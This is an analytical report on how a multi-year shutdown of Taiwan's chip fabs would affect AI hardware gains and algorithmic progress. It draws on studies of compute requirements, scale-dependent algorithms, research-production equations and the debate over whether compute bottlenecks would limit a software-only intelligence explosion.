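Most of the leading design teams work in the United States, and AI now helps them. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to get their Jalapeño chip to tape-out, and describes AI as shortening a design cycle of 18 to 24 months to less than a year. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) also reports that OpenAI halved the usual development time. In November 2026, OpenAI said its models had improved circuits used in Jalapeño and that it was applying the same approach to AMD's hardware. It is also building a model with Synopsys to operate chip-design software, according to *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026).

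AI is still far from designing whole accelerators by itself. The best agent scored only 16.6% on a difficult new test from Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. During an outage, faster tools would let designers finish more designs and check them more thoroughly for faults, but the designs would still have to wait for a fab because designers would be short of manufacturing capacity rather than time.

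Losing new manufacturing processes also does less harm to chip progress than it once did. According to *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025), each new process brings a smaller gain than the last, so progress depends more on design and packaging. Samsung and Intel would continue their own process research. Dally said that Nvidia already makes some chips with Samsung and keeps evaluating other foundries.

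Better memory could help too, if South Korea's memory fabs were still running. A language model has to read its weights from memory to generate each token (a word or part of a word), so memory often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. Rubin's memory delivers 22 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for the B200. Designers could attach faster memory to a chip made on an old process, but they would have to redesign the circuits that connect the two.

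### Why designs depend on a particular fab

Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia's recent chips use processes TSMC has tailored to them. To move a design to Samsung or Intel, engineers would have to lay out and test the circuits again. A company that did this would get chips sooner if Taiwan's fabs were gone for good, but if the outage were short, it would have spent thousands of person-years copying an old chip instead of designing a better one.

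Some design gains also come from adjusting the circuits and the manufacturing process together. In *The Great Divergence*, the chip company MediaTek puts the benefit at up to about half a process generation. This is a vendor's claim, but if it is roughly right, some apparent design progress depends on process engineers with a running fab.

Yield is a further problem, because fabs raise it mainly by making chips in volume. Engineers learn from each batch where defects occur and adjust the machines. In the simplest model, the share of dies without a defect is e<sup>−DA</sup>, where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. For a die of 8 square centimetres, 0.1 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of 45%, and 0.2 gives 20%. If defects doubled in this way at a restarted fab, it would produce less than half as many perfect dies, which could cancel two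 years of design improvements. Real losses would be smaller, because Nvidia can switch off faulty parts of a chip and sell the rest, and they would shrink as production settled down.

### Could companies skip a generation?

Suppose an outage lasts from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. Rubin is in production when the outage starts, and Rubin Ultra is due in 2027 on the same 3-nanometre process, according to TrendForce. By the time the fabs reopen, Nvidia could also have finished the design that follows Rubin Ultra. If so, it would have little commercial reason to make Rubin Ultra first.

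The later design probably would not be ready, though. Engineers would normally have planned it for a newer process. If TSMC had not finished developing that process, they would have to adapt the design to an older one, which fits fewer transistors. They would then need to make the chip, test it and probably correct it, and each new version would take months. Software would lag as well. Dally said six months of tuning made the H100 two and a half to three times as fast on standard tests, so even a working new chip might start well below its potential.

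The safest plan would be to restart with chips that the fabs had made before, then switch to new designs perhaps a year later. Fabs in Arizona could shorten that wait. Once they begin 3-nanometre production, designers could make and correct full chips on that process during an outage, if they could get the chips packaged. Skipping a generation becomes more plausible as Arizona's fabs catch up with Taiwan's.

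Companies might also be able to move AI chips to one newer manufacturing process. If TSMC already had such a process working before the outage, designers could spend the outage preparing chips for it. They could make this move only once, and only if the fabs that run the process survived.

### The 64-fold example

An example from an online debate about pausing AI gives a much larger figure. In the example, Nvidia releases three generations of GPU during a three-year pause, each made on the next TSMC process and four times as good as the last. The same money would buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much compute when the pause ended.

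The example's three-year gain would be too high even with every fab running. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, or a factor of 3.3 over three years. It stayed almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, so nine years of normal progress brought less than the example's three-year gain.

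The example is wrong partly because it treats a gain in speed as a gain per dollar. The GB300 is about 200 times as fast as the P100 but costs 5.5 times as much. Nvidia's main data-centre designs have mostly come about two years apart, so three full generations in three years is also too many. The first of the three generations, Blackwell, stayed in the 5-nanometre family, whereas the example assumed a move to 3 nanometres.

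In a Taiwan outage, the remaining gain would shrink further because TSMC's new processes would be delayed. It would apply only to chips made after the fabs reopened, whereas in a pause it would also apply to chips stockpiled in the meantime.

### An estimate per wafer

A reasonable low estimate is that computing power per wafer would grow 10% in each year of an outage, and a reasonable high estimate is 40%. These estimates are judgements based on the comparisons above.

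| Length of outage | Low (10% a year) | High (40% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1× | 1.4× |
| 2 years | 1.2× | 2.0× |
| 3 years | 1.3× | 2.7× |

The low estimate is slightly below the 12% a year that each die gained between the H100 and Blackwell at 8 bits. It would apply if developers could make little use of shorter numbers and designers had very few test chips. The high estimate is below the 47% and 58% in the 4-bit comparisons because the next cut in number length will be harder and Rubin also benefited from a better manufacturing process. Reaching it requires designers to keep finding new formats and layouts and to test them at a fab outside Taiwan.

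Dean estimates that performance per unit of chip area normally improves 35% a year, including gains from new manufacturing processes. The high estimate is above this because it includes gains from using numbers with fewer bits, which Dean's 16-bit measure excludes. Measured the same way in both cases, progress would be slower during an outage.

Both estimates assume that yields have recovered, and neither includes a one-time move to a newer process. They could overstate the gain in finished accelerators. Packaging and memory, not logic dies, limited the production of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and Rubin needs a larger package than Blackwell. If packaging were still the bottleneck after an outage, getting more from each wafer would help less.

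The high rate is least likely to last through a long outage. At 40% a year, designers would use up Dally's forecast tenfold gain in about seven years. But by then they would have had time to redesign their chips for Samsung's or Intel's newer processes, so further progress would depend less on what TSMC's old ones allowed.

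## What does past research show about finding better algorithms on fixed hardware?

Researchers could keep looking for better algorithms on the chips already in data centres during an outage, and past research suggests they would find many. In a catalogue of ideas behind two leading open models, about half came from published experiments small enough to run on eight modern accelerators. But much of the measured gain from better algorithms appeared only as developers trained larger models, and that part would stop growing when the amount of hardware stopped growing. The usual estimates of algorithmic progress would therefore probably be too high if the stock of chips were fixed.

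### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as how much the computation needed to reach a given result falls each year. At a rate of 3 times a year, a model as good as last year's takes a third of the computation to train. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and some measures are lower.

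The standard figure of about 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, looking only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a later article for Epoch AI, Ho gives a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. The team also assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time, and Ho agrees with a critic that this could have inflated the estimated growth rate as much as ninefold.

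The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a different measure. For each level of capability, Scher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. Averaging the lines with subjective weights gave a 60-fold reduction per year, while the median line gave a 16-fold reduction. Scher expected a reduction of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

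This measures catching up, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A follower can use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. But distillation does little to improve the best models. During an outage, a rate of 60 would indicate how little compute followers need to copy the leaders, but very little about how fast the leaders would advance.

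The lowest of the three estimates of algorithmic progress, about 1.6 times a year, comes from a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants use eight H100s to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as they can. The training text and approximate model size stay the same, so nobody can gain from better data or larger scale. The estimate compares the competition's records with the original training of GPT-2 and covers 2019 to 2026. Of the three measures, this one is closest to the conditions of an outage, although the model is tiny and some of the winning tricks may work only at that size.

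Better data probably explains much of the gap between the low and high figures. Ho's best guess for all of training, including the later stages, is a gain of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10 would imply a gain of about a million-fold. Ho finds it hard to believe that better algorithms produced a gain that large, because the two designs are not that different. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the training data changed far more. Developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do well. Even so, Millidge saw signs in 2025 that new architectures and training methods were starting to matter more again.

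Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. They chose a published training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. With 10<sup>19</sup> operations of training, newer data brought a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The newest recipe and data together improved on the oldest pair by about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57 times a year, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold. The annual rate is close to the speedrun's 1.6, but this is partly a coincidence, since the speedrun excludes better data.

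Researchers could keep improving training data without new chips, though perhaps more slowly than before. Most of the datasets in this experiment were selected from the same web crawl, and the gains from filtering it again are limited. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

These rates are not a good guide to progress in post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a model that reasons before answering. Epoch AI reports an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. But these models also use more computation per answer, which would be a serious drawback when nobody could buy more chips.

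Some developers could improve without any new discovery. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. But developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach the same capability. In an outage, the less efficient developers would have a strong reason to copy more efficient rivals or hire their staff. This would raise the industry's average efficiency more than that of the best developers.

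### How much computing power past discoveries took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training that were used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. For each one, Barnett added up the computation used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, where that paper gave enough detail. The catalogue also records the speed of the hardware, because some ideas need many chips at once but only for a short time.

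Some of the most important ideas took very little computation. The Transformer, the architecture behind almost all modern language models, took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations on one machine with eight chips, which together were about a hundredth as fast as eight H100s. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took almost no computation in total but needed hardware as fast as 50 H100s. A quarter of the 36 improvements used negligible computation. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so a short run is enough to show that they work.

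Barnett then calculated that about half of the improvements would still have been possible if no project could have used more computation than the training of GPT-2. The result was about the same for a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A Taiwan outage would be far milder than either limit, since the leading labs would keep all the chips they already had.

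However, finding better algorithms is requiring more computing power. Among improvements that used a significant amount of computation, the amount rose about 2.5 times a year, and the speed of the hardware rose about 2.1 times. Computing power per dollar improved by only about 1.3 times a year, so part of the increase in speed came from using more expensive hardware. If these trends continue to 2028, the median improvement will take about 1,000 H100s and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is about a month's work if the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. A thousand H100s is only 0.005% of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, so a great many such projects could run during an outage. But each year they would take up a larger share of a stock that had stopped growing.

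Two omissions make these numbers look too encouraging. Barnett counted only the experiments in the final papers, which leaves out failed attempts and early exploration. Most of the papers also do not test their idea at large scale, which can take far more compute than finding it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Leading labs evidently consider experiments worth far more compute than Barnett's catalogue would suggest.

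The catalogue also leaves out post-training, unpublished work at closed labs, and the earlier research that each idea built on. But if researchers had had less compute, they would have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner, so they needed less than they used.

The biggest problem with applying this finding to an outage is that Barnett gives every idea equal weight, so the half that needed little compute could have brought nearly all of the efficiency gain or very little of it.

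### Why the measured gain grew with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas produced the gain in algorithmic efficiency. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that estimate was right, the individual improvements should combine to give the same total.

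The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. They swapped single components of a small modern Transformer for older versions and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move to the Transformer from the LSTM (an older architecture that reads text one piece at a time), reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

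Adding published estimates for three things they had not tested (better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and models that use only some of their parts at a time) raised the total to about 76-fold, which was still 290 times too small.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach the performance level from the earlier tests, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

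The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because the two architectures improve at different rates. A model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, falls towards a floor as training compute *C* rises. The part above the floor shrinks in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for the Transformer but only *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as *C*<sup>0.28</sup> (1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28), nearly doubling every time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

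Extending these curves to the scale of training in 2023 gave the following reconstruction:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Does the gain depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early form of Transformer | 352× | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data (the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022) | 3.7× | Yes |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | Little or not at all |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

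The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the factors multiply. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many smaller improvements might explain the gap.

If this is right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from one old discovery, the Transformer, becoming more valuable as models grew. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, illustrates this with an imaginary industry that switches to Transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of its models until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold in that time, the standard method counts a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody has improved them. The post guesses that improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself, have brought less than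 a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year.

Gundlach and colleagues show how much measured efficiency gains depend on the algorithm used for comparison. As modern Transformers are trained with ever more compute, their efficiency seems to rise by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of a simpler Transformer. The growth relative to LSTMs comes entirely from scale, so an outage would end it at once.

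This study's weakness is how far it extrapolates. Its models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a 2017 chip. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured small-scale results fixed, moves the estimated total gain from 3,360-fold to as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across that whole range, so that finding is much more certain than the size of the total. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, and better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap.

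There is little independent evidence at larger scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) considers whether algorithms improve faster at 10<sup>25</sup> operations than at 10<sup>21</sup>, but it had too little data to test this, so it assumes that scale makes no difference. Ho finds the scale-dependent explanation fairly persuasive but points to some evidence against relying on it too heavily. Epoch AI's article notes that AI capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which Ho attributes mainly to better data. This gives some support to the view that progress would continue in an outage, although the stock of chips for experiments and other uses was growing fast that year.

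Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results of Gundlach's team as pre-training progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. The difference gives a rough idea of how much of the usual rate depends on training ever larger models. In an outage, a frontier lab would stay at its current scale rather than fall back to small models, so it would keep the benefits it already had, but they would stop growing.

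### Do the largest advances need large experiments?

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They divided well-known advances into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. From published results, they estimated that among the compute-dependent advances, the Transformer was worth a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text, a factor of 7 to 11. The compute-independent advances were much smaller. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and rotary embeddings, which tell the model each word's position, were each worth a factor of about 1.7.

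The team then tested several of these advances on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two compute-dependent advances reduced the smaller model's efficiency to 0.67 and 0.52 times the baseline, but roughly broke even in the larger model, at 0.93 and 0.96 times. Three compute-independent advances together made the smaller model 3.5 times as efficient.

These experiments only weakly support the division between compute-dependent and compute-independent advances. The larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one, and neither compute-dependent advance beat the baseline. The gain from the three supposedly compute-independent advances also fell from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold in the larger model. Researchers also disagree on how to classify the main examples. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of two.

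Josephson, a member of the team, drew a stronger conclusion in a summary for Epoch AI's newsletter, writing that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate" as well as to produce their gains. Josephson guessed that compute-dependent advances accounted for about 99% of the historical gain. If those advances did need large experiments, an outage would hold back the most valuable discoveries as well as their use.

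A commenter objected that this gets the history wrong. The three largest advances in the study were the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. Their inventors found all three using around 10<sup>19</sup> operations or less, which one H100 can perform in about an hour and which is about ten million times less than a frontier training run uses. Barnett's figure for the Transformer is a few times higher, but still far below a frontier run. The commenter also pointed out that the experiments tested whether multi-query attention made models more efficient to train, although it is meant to make them more efficient to run.

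The part of the objection that matters for an outage is that small experiments can reveal a good idea even if it works less well at small scale. Researchers can test it at several small sizes, see how the benefit changes, and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute, as noted in another comment on Josephson's summary.

The objection is right about where the ideas came from. Sanderson and colleagues write that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments. But the objection is less convincing about how easily researchers can tell which ideas will still work at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, on the many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers have to run larger tests to weed these out. Josephson also argues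 that small experiments have grown, since a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s for one. That fits the growth in Barnett's catalogue.

DeepSeek-V3 shows that a developer short of chips can become very efficient. US export controls restricted its developer's access to the best chips, yet the final training run took only 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's similarly capable Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on faster chips. DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence for the claim that hardware limits don't matter much, because 2.8 million GPU-hours is still a large run, and several of DeepSeek's methods work best at that sort of scale. DeepSeek could also build on research from companies that had no such shortage, which would be harder if everyone were short of chips at once.

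### Finding an improvement and benefiting from it

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Barnett measured what it takes to find an improvement. Gundlach and colleagues measured when it pays off. An idea can be cheap to find and still need enormous computers to be worth much, as the Transformer was. For an outage, the combinations look like this:

| | Pays off on existing hardware | Pays off mainly with more hardware |
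|---|---|---|
| **Small experiments are enough to find it** | Developers use it during the outage | It could wait until production returns |
| **Finding it takes large experiments** | Developers use it, but can test fewer such ideas | Researchers may miss it until production returns |

Most improvements, including better data, faster software and most small changes to architecture, would probably help on existing hardware, so developers would use them as they became available.

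Gains that depend on larger scale could accumulate, but even these would rarely go completely unused. The Transformer already beat the LSTM at the small sizes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and its lead grew with scale. If researchers found something similar during an outage, and it halved the compute needed for training at the largest scale available, they would adopt it immediately. If a tenfold increase in compute later doubled its advantage, as it nearly did for the Transformer, only that second doubling would have required more chips, and it would come gradually as developers built larger clusters.

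An idea would go unused until better hardware arrived if it were useless or harmful at every scale that existing hardware allowed. For example, Epoch AI suggests that training on human ratings and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2, although researchers could have thought of both much earlier. But the leading labs in an outage would start from much larger models than GPT-2, and they could combine their existing chips or train for longer to try an idea at a somewhat larger scale. An improvement would remain unused for the whole outage only if it needed a larger scale than labs could reach in these ways.

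Researchers might also stop looking for ideas of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. Better algorithms help as long as *A* is below *T*. Once *A* reaches *T*, capability stays at *T*<sup>2</sup> until compute increases. If real progress worked like this, a long outage could leave a large stock of unused ideas.

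But they add that researchers may have found so many algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. If compute were fixed, researchers would have little reason to look for methods that need more than anyone has, and no good way to test them. They might turn to methods that get more out of small training runs, as university labs already do to some extent. Barnett also thinks strict limits could shift research in this direction. This shift would help AI progress during the outage and leave a smaller rebound afterwards.

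How far research shifted would depend on how long people expected the outage to last. A lab that expected Taiwan's fabs back within a year would have good reason to prepare for larger models, and could plan by extrapolating from small experiments. If the fabs had been destroyed and replacements were many years away, it would make more sense to get as much as possible out of existing chips. Shorter outages would therefore give researchers more reason to save up ideas for larger computers, but less time to find them.

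An algorithmic progress rate of 3 times a year is a poor starting point for an outage because part of it came from making models larger. That part would largely stop even if researchers kept finding new ideas as quickly as before. The evidence on scale does not show how much discovery would slow once experiments had to compete for a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats past scale-dependence as only weak evidence that past rates of progress are a bad guide to future ones.

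## How much would algorithmic progress slow if computing power stopped growing?

Algorithms would probably keep improving if computing power were frozen, but by a smaller percentage each year. If developers normally triple algorithmic efficiency every year, they might improve it two- to fivefold during a two-year freeze, instead of ninefold. The range is wide partly because researchers disagree about how far extra human or AI labour can make up for experiments developers couldn't run.

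### A model of research on fixed hardware

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, adapt a standard equation from the economics of research. The pace of algorithmic progress depends on how good the algorithms already are and on how much compute researchers have for experiments:

dA/dt = k A<sup>1−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
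- *E* is experiment compute, the computing power that goes into testing ideas.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra compute helps. If λ is 1, doubling the compute doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, it raises the pace by about 40%.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same compute raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.
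- *k* is a constant that depends on the units.

Now suppose *E* stops growing, so that kE<sup>λ</sup> is constant. Let A<sub>0</sub> be the efficiency when the freeze starts and *g* its growth rate at that moment. Then kE<sup>λ</sup> equals gA<sub>0</sub><sup>β</sup>, and multiplying both sides of the research equation by βA<sup>β−1</sup> gives

d(A<sup>β</sup>)/dt = βgA<sub>0</sub><sup>β</sup>

The right-hand side never changes, so A<sup>β</sup> rises in a straight line. Solving for *A* gives

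A(t) = A<sub>0</sub>(1 + βgt)<sup>1/β</sup>

As an illustration, take an initial growth rate of 3 times a year, which makes *g* the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10.

| Length of freeze | Gain if β = 1 | Gain if β = 0.5 | Gain on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.1× | 2.4× | 3× |
| 2 years | 3.2× | 4.4× | 9× |
| 3 years | 4.3× | 7.0× | 27× |

Algorithmic progress would slow but never stop. Two years after computing power stopped growing, algorithmic efficiency would still be growing by a factor of 1.4 a year if β is 1, or 1.7 a year if β is 0.5.

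*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) provides a way to check these values of β, using OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT. Each year, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7 times and its staff 2.3 times, while algorithms became about 3 times as efficient. With a weight of two-thirds on compute and one-third on staff, the ratio of λ to β is about 0.95. λ is unlikely to be much above 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so β is unlikely to be much above 1 either. If β were far below 0.5, λ would be too, and the extra compute and staff would have contributed surprisingly little.

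The ratio is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill point out that OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies, whose research inputs probably grew more slowly. Counting those inputs would raise the ratio, which for any given λ means a lower β and a milder slowdown.

The equation also leaves out research staff, whom a lab could keep hiring during an outage. If staff kept growing 2.3-fold a year and accounted for a third of research input, the two-year gain would rise from 3.2-fold to 3.9-fold with β at 1, and from 4.4-fold to 5.1-fold with β at 0.5. Hiring that fast would be hard to finance if the outage also damaged the economy.

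### Why a freeze would not stop progress at once

An AI system's time horizon, a measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR, is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. To forecast time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues assume that they depend on effective training compute and that algorithms improve according to the research equation. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. The growth of time horizons is therefore proportional to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth would halve the growth of time horizons.

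They checked one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families over about four orders of magnitude, though they levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, an AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

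The rule holds only once growth has settled at its long-run rate, as the researchers note, so it does not imply that progress would stop on the first day of an outage if compute stopped growing. They can ignore the adjustment period because compute has been growing so fast that the period lasts only months. With β at 1 and OpenAI's growth rates, half of any gap between current growth and the long-run rate closes in about eight months.

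The adjustment is slower when compute stops growing. Efficiency's growth rate falls towards zero, but ever more slowly. If β is 1 and efficiency starts out tripling each year, its growth rate takes 0.9 years to halve, another 1.8 to halve again, and another 3.6 to halve a third time. An outage of two or three years would end long before the long-run rule described it well.

Growth in time horizons would slow more than algorithmic progress, because training compute would be frozen too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a tenfold rise in effective compute makes horizons 2.8 times as long. This estimate and the algorithmic gains in the table above imply that horizons would grow only 1.7- to 2-fold in a two-year freeze. If horizons kept doubling every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, they would grow about 11-fold over the same two years.

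The proportional rule may also fit recent years less well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's estimate that AI time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The rule could explain this speedup only if compute growth had also sped up by more than half. Better training methods and AI's own help with research probably explain some of the speedup, and they would not disappear when chip deliveries stopped.

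### Can researchers replace experiments?

How much a freeze in computing power would slow algorithmic progress depends on whether a lab with plenty of researchers can manage with fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, researchers and experiments. If the elasticity is zero, adding more of one input is useless without more of the other. If it is above 1, either can largely replace the other.

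In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily compute and people can substitute for each other in AI research. They measured how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from people to compute as compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. Their data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

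The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor was 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. Researchers short of computing power could choose their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones, and enough AI researchers might speed up progress without any new chips.

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute differently, as the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each such experiment has become more expensive, even relative to wages, because the largest models have grown so fast. With this measure, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments. AI progress could then accelerate on fixed hardware only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, which they consider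 fairly implausible.

An elasticity of zero need not badly hurt research in an outage. The number of near-frontier experiments labs can run is their research compute divided by the compute for a full training run. In a freeze, the largest training runs would stop growing too, so labs could run about as many of these experiments as before. However, they could not speed up research by adding researchers.

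Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they applied to every lab in every year a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024, one part research to three parts training. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is very different, with 90% going to experiments and other unreleased training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of 2.58, but if the ratio changed over time, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. Both estimates also use data from only four companies.

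### What a fifth of the compute would do

A reader who disputed Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* guessed that algorithmic progress would be about 2 times slower if a lab kept its human researchers but had a fifth of its compute. This assumes that the pace of research is roughly proportional to the square root of compute, which would make progress 2.2 times slower. A survey of AI researchers suggested a slightly smaller effect.

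If AI did all the research, the same cut would make progress about 3.5 times slower. The AI researchers would run on chips too, so the lab would lose most of its workforce as well as most of its experiments. The slowdown would be less than fivefold because adding parallel workers helps less than making each worker faster.

These figures are for a cut in compute, which slows progress immediately. Under a freeze, the shortage builds up gradually, as the lab falls further behind the compute it would otherwise have had. If compute normally triples each year, a frozen lab has a fifth of its expected compute after about a year and a half. By the research equation, progress would then be 1.8 times slower than trend if β is 0.5, and 2.6 times slower if β is 1. The reader's guess of 2 falls between them, which suggests that the values of β in the table are reasonable, though it isn't independent proof.

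Labs might also lose some of the computing power they already have. Governments could requisition data centres, or companies could move chips from research to serving paying customers to stay solvent. Algorithmic progress would then slow from the start.

### The case that compute need not be a bottleneck

The main debate about AI research on fixed hardware is whether AI could set off a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms make those systems better researchers, and progress accelerates without new chips. The debate is not about Taiwan, but an outage there would create the fixed-hardware conditions assumed in it.

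Sceptics say that experiments would soon hold everything up. Epoch AI has made this case using an elasticity of 0.7, taken from American manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson works out what such numbers imply. Any elasticity below 1 sets a maximum speed for research, however many brilliant AI researchers a lab adds. If labour and compute have equal weight, the limits are:

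| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.67 | 4× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.87 | about 100× |
| 1 | no limit |

An elasticity of 0.7 implies that progress could become at most about 6 times faster. Davidson finds limits that low implausible and thinks the true elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. Manufacturing studies usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of workers to machines, whereas millions of AI researchers would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be about 6 times faster if everyone in their field were as good as its best people.

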